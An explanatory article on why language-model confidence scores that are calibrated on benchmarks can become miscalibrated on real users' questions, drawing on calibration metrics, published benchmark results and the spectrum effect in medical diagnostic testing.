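# Why a language model's confidence can be calibrated on benchmarks and miscalibrated in use

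## Confidence, calibration and the population they are measured on

A large language model writes its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones. To help people tell them apart, developers attach a confidence score to each answer, a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that the answer is correct. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Developers normally check this on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Users ask different questions, and scores that are calibrated on the benchmark may not be calibrated on theirs.

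Suppose a team builds a system that answers employees' questions about a company's software. On a benchmark of several thousand questions, answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The team can accept one error in five, so it sends out answers scoring 0.8 or higher without review and passes the rest to a person. A month later, it checks a sample of the unreviewed answers and finds that only 70% of those with a score of 0.8 are right. Nobody has changed the model, the prompt or the threshold, but the employees' questions differ from those in the benchmark.

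The figures in that story are invented, but Alves and Vermeersch (2026) measured a drop of this kind in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. They trained a small classifier to score the answers of one open model with two billion parameters. On fresh questions from the training datasets, answers that scored 0.5 or more were right 95% of the time. On six other question-answering datasets, with the same model, classifier and threshold, they were right 88% of the time, so the error rate among answers that would go unreviewed rose from 5% to 12%. The new questions were harder for the model, which got 65% of them right, against 81% of the earlier ones, and the scores were also distributed differently. The data do not separate the two causes.

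### Where the scores come from

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts methods for scoring a model's confidence into three families. Token-probability methods combine the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. Stated-confidence methods prompt the model to give a number for how sure it is. Agreement methods ask the model the same question repeatedly and use the share of answers that match the most common one. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), six matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.6.

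It is not clear which of these is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled probabilities, another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and a third in which agreement did better than stated confidence. The paper itself finds that which method does best can depend on how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers stay the same. Small choices within a family also matter. When Alves and Vermeersch averaged token probabilities over the answer alone, the score separated right from wrong answers fairly well. When they averaged over everything the model had generated, including formatting, it separated them much less well. Their own classifier uses the model's internal activations, so it falls outside the three families, but the definitions below apply to any score, including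 the classifier's.

### Calibration and how far a score is from it

The standard definition of perfect calibration is that, for every score s,

P(correct | score = s) = s.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, whose definitions papers on language models still cite, explain that if a calibrated model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. They define this probability over a joint distribution of inputs and correct labels, so a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the population. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) makes this explicit by defining both calibration and calibration error with respect to a distribution D. For a language model, two populations matter. The benchmark population is the questions on which someone measured calibration, in the proportions in which they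 occur there. The deployment population is the questions the system receives in use, in the proportions in which it receives them.

A toy benchmark of ten answers can show how the usual measures work. Five answers have a confidence score of 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have a score of 0.6, and two are right. Overall accuracy is 60%.

The calibration curve plots the share of correct answers at each score. Here it passes through 0.8 at a score of 0.9, and through 0.4 at a score of 0.6. Both points are below the diagonal, where a perfectly calibrated curve would lie, so the model is overconfident. Forecasters were comparing probabilities with outcomes long before language models existed. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau, and it rained half the time when the forecast probability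 was 0.8 or higher.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number. Since many scores can take almost any value, researchers first group the answers into bins of similar confidence:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|.

In the toy benchmark, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2 and each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. ECE ignores the direction of the error, so some studies also report the signed difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which here is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, reports this difference for 11 models. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. This average gap combines overconfidence on logic puzzles from a law-school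 admission test with underconfidence on science trivia.

ECE is also somewhat sensitive to the choice of bins and the sample size. Stated confidence tends to cluster at a few round values such as 95 and 100, so a small change in the bins can move many answers at once. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that ECE differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 bins and 20. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and computed ECE on samples of 200 predictions. The estimates were well above the true error of zero, because chance produces gaps between confidence and accuracy in small bins and ECE counts every gap as positive.

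### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A team that wants to decide which answers to review needs something besides calibration. It needs the wrong answers to have lower scores than the right ones. Using scores for this is called failure prediction, and the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

AUROC = P(a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one) + ½ × P(the two tie).

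An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation of correct from wrong answers, and 0.5 means none. The toy benchmark has six correct and four wrong answers, which makes 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 12 of them, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher score in 2. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. This interpretation in terms of pairs comes from radiology, where *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* (1982) compared a randomly chosen diseased patient with a randomly chosen healthy one.

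Coverage is closer to what an operator has to decide:

coverage = answers with a score at or above the threshold ÷ all answers.

With a threshold of 0.8, the toy system accepts five of its ten answers, so coverage is 50%, and the accepted answers are 80% accurate. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises coverage to 100% and reduces accuracy to 60%. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats the choice of threshold as a trade-off between coverage and accuracy, and defines coverage with respect to a fixed distribution of inputs.

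Good calibration does not guarantee good failure prediction. Suppose the toy model had given every answer a score of 0.6. Since 60% of the answers are right, ECE would be zero. But AUROC would be 0.5, because every right answer ties with every wrong one, and any threshold would accept either all ten answers or none. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the same constant of 0.6 to make this point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC next to the calibration measures for this reason.

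In the experiments of Alves and Vermeersch, the small model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07, among the lowest of the eight methods they compared. But it took only eight distinct values, most of them near the model's overall accuracy, and no threshold on it could select a set of answers that was 95% accurate. Their trained classifier had a worse ECE, 0.22, but its AUROC was 0.88, and it could accept 62% of the answers at the same accuracy target. A simple rescaling of the classifier's scores cut its ECE to 0.006 on that data without changing their order, and so without changing the AUROC. Such rescaling cannot fix a score that ranks answers badly. An AUROC of 0.88 is high for the field. Yona and colleagues find that published values for factual question answering mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error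 rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A lower Brier score is better. The toy benchmark gives 0.225 and the constant score of 0.6 gives 0.24, so the scores that carry some information do slightly better, although their ECE is much worse. The reason is clear from a standard decomposition, which Alves and Vermeersch also use. The Brier score equals the squared calibration gaps (0.025 in the toy case), minus a term for how far accuracy at each score departs from overall accuracy (0.04), plus overall accuracy times overall error rate (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). For the constant score, the first two terms are both zero, which leaves 0.24.

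### The weights in the average

ECE is an average over answers, so the population determines how much weight each confidence level gets. Roelofs and colleagues distinguish two things that determine calibration error: the calibration curve and the distribution of confidence scores. A change in either will change the result.

A model's ECE can rise even if its calibration curve stays fixed. Suppose the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.02 in the model's high-confidence bin and 0.20 in its low-confidence bin. If 90% of a benchmark's answers fall in the high bin, ECE is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.038. If users ask questions that put half the answers in each bin, ECE is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.11. The error almost triples, even though the model is exactly as reliable at any given score as before. This is the mild case, because it assumes that the curve itself does not change.

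The Brier score also depends on the population, as Brier himself pointed out. He wrote that a good match between forecasts and outcomes does not settle how useful the forecasts are, since one also has to know how often the forecaster used each probability. The last term of the decomposition depends on the population too. It is 0.24 when 60% of the answers are right and 0.09 when 90% are, so a Brier score of 0.15 would be respectable on the harder set of questions but worse than a constant forecast on the easier one. Coverage also changes with the population. On their six new datasets, Alves and Vermeersch chose a new threshold to get back to 95% accuracy, using the same answers they then evaluated, which is the most favourable way to choose it. Even then, their classifier could let through only 21% of the answers, down from 62%.

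### What a current evaluation reports

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how researchers now report calibration. It introduced ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 private multiple-choice questions, with 50 in each of four categories: spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, recall of particular words from well-known books, and "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The team prompted 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, running each model three times. They used the Brier score as the main measure and also reported ECE over ten bins. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

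| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

ECE and Brier score can rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has a slightly worse ECE than Opus 4.1 but a clearly better Brier score. The small differences in ECE among the top models probably mean little, because each run has only 200 questions and Roelofs and colleagues found that ECE is biased at that sample size.

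Calibration varied by category. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the arithmetic questions. On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to state 25% confidence but guess right more often than that, so they were underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. Each figure in the table weights the four categories equally, because the benchmark has 50 questions of each kind. It seems unlikely that any system's users ask the four kinds of question equally often.

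Some of the conclusions would hold for a different mix of the four categories. Flash-Lite's Brier score is worse in every category than the 0.1875 expected from honest guessing, and since the Brier score is an average over answers, no reweighting of the categories could bring it below that. But a different mix of the same questions could well break the tie between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

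Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, list calibration's dependence on the population it is measured on among their reasons for calling it an insufficient criterion. Medicine has long had a similar problem with diagnostic tests, whose measured accuracy can change with the patients in the study. Readers of published results for language models need to know which numbers describe the model alone and which also depend on the questions used to test it.

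## The spectrum effect in medical tests and its parallel in language models

Researchers evaluate a diagnostic test by comparing its results with a reference standard, a method they trust to determine whether a patient has the disease. For a urinary infection, this might be a laboratory culture. The two results place each patient in one of four cells of a table, and the usual measures of a test's performance are ratios of the counts in those cells.

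Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, imagine a doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and sore throats. About 10% of such patients in the practice have a bacterial infection. According to one report, the test is positive in 72% of people who have an infection and negative in 92% of those who don't. For 1,000 patients, that gives:

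| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Test negative | 28 | 828 | 856 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease (here 100 of 1,000, or 10%). Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who test positive (72 of 100, or 72%), and specificity is the share of patients without the disease who test negative (828 of 900, or 92%). The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct (72 of 144, or 50%), and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct (828 of 856, or about 97%).

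Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one column, while the predictive values use both. Adding another 100 infected patients of the same kind would double both counts in the first column and leave sensitivity at 72%. But 144 of 216 positive results would then be correct, so the positive predictive value would rise to 67%. In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe how doctors, because of this arithmetic, habitually treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test and expect only the predictive values to change with prevalence.

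Doctors can then use likelihood ratios to apply published figures to their own clinic. The ratio for a positive result is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), here 0.72 ÷ 0.08 = 9. The odds of infection before the test are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 9 gives even odds, which is the 50% in the table. The ratio for a negative result is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, or about 0.30.

The imaginary doctor finds a second report on the same test, which puts sensitivity and specificity at 97% each. On those figures, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection instead of 50%. The figures differ because the researchers recruited different people. The first team studied a sample of the general population. The second compared 40 patients with a bacterial infection from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic to 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic. The doctor adjusted for prevalence in both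 cases, but that didn't correct for the difference in patients.

### Very sick patients and very healthy ones

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* why so many tests had seemed promising at first but proved worthless. They reviewed a series of investigations, including studies of the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for infection, and found two recurring faults. In some studies, the diseased and healthy patients covered too narrow a range, which made the test look better than it was at ruling a disease in or out. In others, the researchers did not keep the reading of the test separate from the diagnosis, so knowledge of one could influence the other. Ransohoff and Feinstein wrote of a "spectrum" of patients, and others later coined the term "spectrum bias".

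Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, separate the spectrum effect on sensitivity from the effect on specificity. Sensitivity depends on how ill the patients with the disease are, so a study of the "sickest of the sick" will probably overstate it. Specificity depends on what other conditions the patients without the disease have, so a study whose comparison group is the "wellest of the well" will probably overstate specificity.

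One example is a blood test for acute heart failure in emergency patients who are short of breath. The test was correctly negative in 76% of the study's 842 patients without acute heart failure (its specificity). But 72 of the 842 had a chronically weak heart and were breathless for some other reason, such as bronchitis. Their average level of the hormone that the test measures was about three times as high as that of the rest. Leaving out these 72 patients, fewer than one in ten of the comparison group, would have raised the specificity to about 82%.

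Leaving out unclear results can have the same effect. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* (Newman and Kohn, 2020) compares three studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. Two small studies, with 146 patients in total, found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The third enrolled 183 consecutive patients and required the person scanning to answer yes or no even when the image was ambiguous. It found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Newman and Kohn think the first two studies may have excluded ambiguous scans, though they can't confirm it.

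Catalog of Bias' *Spectrum bias* describes a review of meta-analyses in which studies of severe cases and healthy controls overstated accuracy the most, by a factor of 4.9 in the diagnostic odds ratio (the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so it is uncertain how much extreme groups inflate accuracy on average.

### One dipstick, two kinds of patient

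*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (Lachs et al., 1992) shows the effect in urine dipstick tests. The study included 366 consecutive adults at an urban emergency department and walk-in clinic whose doctors had decided to test their urine. Before the dipstick test, the doctor wrote down the patient's symptoms and an estimate of the probability of infection. Technologists who didn't know these estimates then did the dipstick test and a culture on every sample.

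The dipstick had a sensitivity of 92% (95% interval 82% to 98%) in the 107 patients who had many of the typical symptoms and whom doctors had given a better than even chance of infection. In the other 259 it was 56%, with a printed interval of 3% to 79%. The lower limit is oddly far from the estimate and looks like a misprint for something near 30%, but the two groups' intervals don't overlap either way. Ransohoff and Feinstein's other fault, a diagnosis influenced by the test result, is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because the readers were blinded and every patient had the same reference standard.

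The dipstick's overall sensitivity is an average over the two groups:

sensitivity = sum over groups of (share of diseased patients in the group) × (probability of a positive test for a diseased patient in the group).

If nine out of ten infected patients in a clinic had typical symptoms, overall sensitivity would be 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 56%, or about 88%. If only half did, it would be 74%, so a doctor with a different case mix needs a different average. In *Spectrum bias*, Willis (2008) defines the term as the effect that a change in patient case mix may have on a test's performance, and warns that published studies mostly report such averages over broad populations.

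### Why cases near the cut-off matter

A common reason for the variation is that many diseases have no natural boundary. Doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting blood glucose is above a threshold, but glucose varies continuously. Brenner and Gefeller (1997), in *Variation of sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratios and predictive values with disease prevalence*, analysed the case where disease is a continuous trait cut at a threshold and the test measures that trait with some error. If the threshold is 7.0 mmol/L, a tiny error can make a person whose true glucose is 7.1 test negative, while a person at 12 would test negative only if the error were very large. Most mistakes therefore involve people near the threshold, and sensitivity and specificity depend on how many such people are in the population.

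Usher-Smith and colleagues used a similar approach in two simulations. In one, they shifted the whole population up or down while keeping the threshold fixed. When the average person is far below the threshold, few people have the disease, and most of those who do are only just above it. The test misses many of them, so sensitivity is low. Most healthy people are far below the threshold, so specificity is high. Shifting the population up reverses the pattern. Across the simulated range, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30%, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

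In the other simulation, most people were either clearly healthy or clearly ill. A study can get such a sample by taking its cases from a hospital and its controls from the community. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%, compared with 85% and 95% at the same prevalence in the first simulation. So a test can perform differently in two populations even when they have the same prevalence.

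Prevalence also doesn't reliably predict whether a test's sensitivity will rise or fall. Newman and Kohn point out that iron deficiency is both more common and more severe in Tanzania than in the United States, so signs such as pallor are probably more sensitive there. With prostate cancer, sensitivity can be lower where prevalence is higher. Where blood screening is widespread, doctors find more cancers, but many of the extra ones are too small to feel, so a physical examination will miss a larger share.

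### How much accuracy varies between studies

Two analyses in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* examined whether accuracy varied with prevalence in published studies. The first, from 2013, covered 23 meta-analyses, each pooling at least ten studies of one test. In 8 of them (35%), sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence. Usher-Smith and colleagues report that specificity fell on average by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in prevalence, while sensitivity showed no consistent trend. Within single meta-analyses, some differences between low and high prevalence reached 40 percentage points.

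The later, much larger analysis by Murad and colleagues covered 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses in 92 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence. They excluded case-control studies, where researchers recruit sick and healthy people separately and so fix the prevalence themselves. Within each meta-analysis, they sorted the studies into four groups, from lowest to highest prevalence. Compared with the first group, the odds of detecting a true case were 1.17, 1.32 and 1.47 times as high in the second, third and fourth groups. The odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.74, 0.65 and 0.47 times as high.

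A test with a sensitivity of 80% in the lowest group would have a sensitivity of about 85% in the highest, and a specificity of 90% would fall to about 81%. This average effect is moderate, but it would nearly double the rate of false alarms, which matters when doctors use a test on large numbers of healthy people.

These figures don't show how much of the variation comes from the spectrum of patients. Murad and colleagues mention other possible causes, including errors in the reference standard and differences in the threshold studies used. If doctors in high-prevalence clinics called more borderline results positive, sensitivity would rise and specificity would fall even with identical patients. Only 14 of the 92 reviews discussed spectrum as a possible influence on accuracy, and 7 analysed their studies by prevalence, so few could help to separate these causes.

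### Is it a bias?

Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, preferred the term "spectrum effect", as do Usher-Smith and colleagues, because a test's accuracy inherently varies between subgroups. On this view, both of the dipstick's sensitivities can be correct, and researchers should report them separately or, where subgroups are too small, model how accuracy depends on patients' characteristics. "Bias" still seems the right word for a study whose mix of patients misleads readers about the test's accuracy in its intended use, like the one with orthopaedic controls.

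Goehring and colleagues defined spectrum effect and spectrum bias differently, and Elie and Coste (2008) adopt their definitions in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*. A spectrum effect occurs when sensitivity or specificity differs between subgroups, and a spectrum bias occurs only when the likelihood ratios differ too. Doctors use likelihood ratios to update a patient's probability of disease, so a difference that leaves the ratios unchanged should not alter a doctor's decision.

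Elie and Coste studied this in 1,781 French women who had a cervical smear. Among 1,320 women at routine screening, 5% had abnormal tissue, and the smear had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94%. Among 461 women whom doctors had referred after an earlier abnormal smear, 62% had abnormal tissue, and the smear had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 60%. The positive likelihood ratio was 12.3 in screening and 2.3 in the referral clinic. This difference would change decisions, because at the prevalence in the screening group, a positive smear means about a 41% chance of abnormal tissue, but a doctor who used the referral clinic's ratio would estimate 12%.

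Some of that gap came from the pathologists reading the slides. When pathologists read the same smears without knowing the woman's history or where she came from, the two positive likelihood ratios moved closer together, to 9.0 and 3.9. After adjustment for other factors, the setting no longer had a significant effect on the likelihood ratios. In the ordinary readings, age was independently associated with sensitivity and specificity but not with the likelihood ratios, so it had an effect without a detectable bias.

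Taken strictly, though, an effect without a bias is impossible. The two likelihood ratios together fix both sensitivity and specificity; for instance,

specificity = (positive ratio − 1) ÷ (positive ratio − negative ratio).

So if sensitivity or specificity changes, at least one ratio must change too. Goehring's distinction is still useful in a weaker sense, because the change may be too small to detect or to matter, or it may affect only positive results when the decision depends on negative ones.

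### The parallel with confidence scores

A system that reviews its low-confidence answers is running a kind of diagnostic test for wrong answers. The medical works above support parts of this comparison. Usher-Smith and colleagues extend the spectrum effect from yes-or-no tests to risk scores, which are predicted probabilities, as confidence scores are. Newman and Kohn consider the effect in machine-learning programs that read pathology slides. Applying the spectrum effect to language models' confidence is an inference, as are the individual matches in this table.

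| Diagnostic testing | Confidence in a language model's answers |
|---|---|
| Patient | Question, with the model's answer to it |
| Disease | Wrong answer |
| Reference standard | Answer key or human grader |
| Positive test | Confidence below the threshold |
| Sensitivity | Share of wrong answers with low confidence |
| Specificity | Share of right answers with high confidence |
| Prevalence | Overall error rate |
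| Negative predictive value | Accuracy of the answers that go out without review |
| Severity of disease | Difficulty of the question |
| Clinic where doctors will use the test | Deployment population |
| Study of the very sick and the very healthy | Benchmark of trivial and near-impossible questions |
| Leaving out unclear test results | Leaving out answers with middling confidence |

Calibration is similar to the predictive values, since both describe how cases with a given result turn out. Doctors have long accepted that predictive values depend on prevalence, so it shouldn't be surprising if calibration fails to carry over to users' questions when the model's error rate on them is different. But if users ask harder questions and the confidence scores fall by the right amount, the scores stay calibrated. Failure prediction is closer to sensitivity and specificity, which doctors expected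 to be stable. AUROC, which summarises the two over all thresholds, also depends on case mix.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gets 10% of easy questions wrong and 50% of hard ones. Its low-confidence flag marks 40% of the wrong answers to easy questions and 80% of those to hard ones. It also marks 10% of the right answers to easy questions and 30% of those to hard ones. These rates are the same on the benchmark and in use. Only the share of easy questions changes, from 50% on the benchmark to 90% in use.

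| | Benchmark | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30% | 14% |
| Sensitivity of the flag | 73% | 54% |
| Specificity of the flag | 83% | 89% |
| Flagged answers that are wrong | 65% | 44% |
| Unflagged answers that are wrong | 12% | 7.7% |

Sensitivity falls and specificity rises as errors become rarer, the pattern Murad and colleagues found. Suppose the team knows that users see an error rate of 14% and, like the doctor, combines it with the benchmark's sensitivity and specificity. It would expect 41% of flagged answers to be wrong, which is close to the true 44%. But it would also expect 5.0% of unflagged answers to be wrong, when the true figure is about 1.5 times as high. The positive likelihood ratio changes little (4.3 to 4.9), but the negative one, which matters more to a team that sends out unflagged answers without review, rises from 0.32 to 0.51.

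A benchmark made up of very easy and very hard questions can exaggerate how well a confidence score detects errors much more than this. Suppose a model answers 100 trivial questions correctly and guesses on 100 near-impossible ones with four options each, getting 25 right. A score that is high on every trivial question and low on every near-impossible one flags all 75 wrong answers and clears 100 of the 125 right ones, which gives it a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 80%. Yet it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either group, so it might be useless on users' questions of moderate difficulty. Ransohoff and Feinstein's warning about narrow groups of patients applies here almost unchanged.

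### Where the parallel breaks down

A dipstick test plays no part in causing the urinary infection it detects, but a language model produces both the wrong answer and the signals used to detect it, such as token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers. The error and the failure to detect it can therefore have a common cause. For example, a model that has picked up a popular misconception in training may repeat it with high confidence, because the misconception affects both the answer and the confidence score.

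In medicine, a related fault in the reference standard is called incorporation bias. As Kohn and colleagues explain, it arises when researchers use the test result to help decide who has the disease, which makes sensitivity and specificity look too high. One study measured how well a blood protein, troponin T, predicted serious heart events, but it counted heart attacks, which it defined by raised troponin T, among those events. A benchmark would have the same problem if the model graded its own answers instead of being scored against a fixed answer key.

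The threshold mechanism also needs some adjustment. A person either has diabetes or doesn't, depending on which side of the threshold their true glucose falls, whereas difficulty is a probability. A model that samples its answers at random may get the same question right in one run and wrong in the next. Kohn and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tests from prognostic ones, where the outcome depends partly on chance events after the test, and confidence scores are closer to prognostic tests in this respect. Questions with a difficulty around 0.5 correspond to patients near the threshold. On those questions, a score that depended only on the question could not separate right answers from wrong ones, however well it measured difficulty. A score that also depends on the particular answer might do better.

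The severity of an illness is roughly a property of the patient, so two laboratories testing the same blood are looking at the same illness, but the difficulty of a question depends on the model as well as the question. Newman and Kohn make nearly this point about machine-learning programs for pathology. In a contest to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, researchers compared the programs with 11 pathologists on the same 129 slides. The best programs did better than the pathologists, who had been asked to work quickly. Newman and Kohn explain that the selection of slides could have made this result misleading only if the slides were unrealistically hard for humans but easy for the programs; simply being easy or hard would not have been enough. In the same way, two language models given identical benchmark questions can face different case mixes, because a question that is trivial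 for one may be close to a guess for the other.

Doctors can also learn about a test over decades. The studies that Murad and colleagues analysed date from 1961 to 2019, and half of their meta-analyses pooled at least 17 studies of a test. Developers often replace a language model within months. The replacement gets different questions wrong and assigns different scores to its answers, so a table of sensitivities by difficulty for the old model may not apply to the new one, even if users keep asking the same questions.

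## How a change in the mix of questions moves a calibration curve

A new model makes an old calibration curve obsolete, but the curve can also move while the model stays the same. Each point on it is an average. Among the answers with a score of 0.8, some are to questions the model nearly always gets right and others to questions it gets right half the time. The height of the curve at 0.8 depends on how many there are of each. For a population D,

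accuracy at score s in D = average of P(correct | question) over the questions that receive score s in D,

or, in symbols,

P_D(correct | s) = sum over questions q of P_D(q | s) × P(correct | q).

P(correct | q) depends only on the model, but P_D(q | s), each question's share among those with score s, also depends on the population. If users ask a different mix of questions, these shares change and so does the average, even if the model is as likely as before to answer each question correctly.

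This form of the identity assumes that each question always gets the same score. If the model samples its answers and the score varies between runs, the sum still works with P(correct | q, s) in place of P(correct | q).

### Easy questions and hard ones

Suppose a model answers easy questions correctly 90% of the time and hard ones 50% of the time. Its confidence score depends on a signal, such as how familiar the wording is, that identifies the kind of question correctly 75% of the time. The score is 0.8 if the signal indicates an easy question and 0.6 if it indicates a hard one. Among questions of the same kind, the signal doesn't help predict whether the answer is right.

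The benchmark has 500 easy questions, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and 500 hard ones, which it gets right 50% of the time. The model gives a score of 0.8 to 375 of the easy questions and, by mistake, to 125 of the hard ones. It gets 0.9 × 375 + 0.5 × 125 = 400 of these 500 right, or 80%. It gives a score of 0.6 to the other 500 questions, 125 easy and 375 hard, and gets 300 of them right, or 60%. Calibration on the benchmark is perfect because each score matches the model's accuracy on the questions that received it.

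If only 100 of every 1,000 questions in use are easy, the model gives a score of 0.8 to 75 easy questions and 225 hard ones. It gets 180 of these 300 right, or 60%. The table shows the full results for this mix, the benchmark, and a population where 90% of questions are easy.

| | 10% easy | 50% easy (benchmark) | 90% easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers scored 0.8 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy at 0.8 | 60% | 80% | 89% |
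| Accuracy at 0.6 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| Mean confidence | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Overall accuracy | 54% | 70% | 86% |
| ECE | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

ECE is the same in both changed populations, but the consequences differ. A team that can accept one error in five and sends out answers scored 0.8 would get two errors in five on the harder mix. On the easier mix, it would get about one in nine, but would also be paying people to review 30% of the answers even though those answers already meet its target. The model is overconfident on the harder mix and underconfident on the easier one, a pattern that Michael and colleagues describe in human judgments as the "hard-easy" effect.

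On the harder mix, mean confidence falls by only 4 percentage points, while accuracy falls by 16. In this example, the change in mean confidence is (2a − 1)² times the change in accuracy, where a is how often the signal identifies the kind correctly. That factor is 0.25 for a = 0.75 and would be 0.64 for a = 0.9. With a = 0.9, scores calibrated on the same benchmark would be 0.86 and 0.54, and ECE on the harder mix would be about 0.06. With a signal no better than chance, every answer would get a score of 0.7, and ECE would be 0.16. ECE would stay at zero for every mix only if the signal always identified the kind correctly.

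### When calibration carries over

At a score of 0.8, the model gets 90% of the easy questions right and 50% of the hard ones, so the score is too low for the easy questions and too high for the hard ones. The two errors cancel when three easy questions get that score for every hard one. A benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard questions overall happens to produce that ratio at 0.8.

If the score had been calibrated within each kind of question, it would have stayed calibrated when the mix changed. Among questions scored s, the model would have answered a share s of the easy ones correctly, and the same share of the hard ones. The overall share correct at that score would then be s whatever the proportion of easy questions, so the curve would not move. The simplest such score gives 0.9 to every easy question and 0.5 to every hard one, which requires telling the two kinds apart.

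Calibration within each kind of question is sufficient to keep the curve from moving when the mix changes, but it is not necessary. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that, for classifiers, if the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not, accuracy at a given score stays the same if and only if the average true probability over the inputs with that score is the same in both populations. For example, if users ask about geography where the benchmark asked about history, the curve will not move as long as the model is equally accurate on both at each score.

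Their example has a single input x that can be positive or negative. Most inputs are negative in the first population and positive in the second, but x and −x always have the same score and the same true probability, so the calibration curve doesn't move. The classifier is equally miscalibrated in both populations, because a score of 0.75 goes with a true probability of 0.5 in each.

Since developers rarely know in advance how the mix will change, one approach is to calibrate within many overlapping groups at once, which is called multicalibration. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) includes a theorem on how this calibration carries over to a new population. The theorem requires that some combination of the groups approximates how much more or less common each input has become. In the example above, easy questions became a fifth as common and hard ones 1.8 times as common, so two groups would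 be enough. More groups would be needed if users also asked more questions in a language that the model handled badly.

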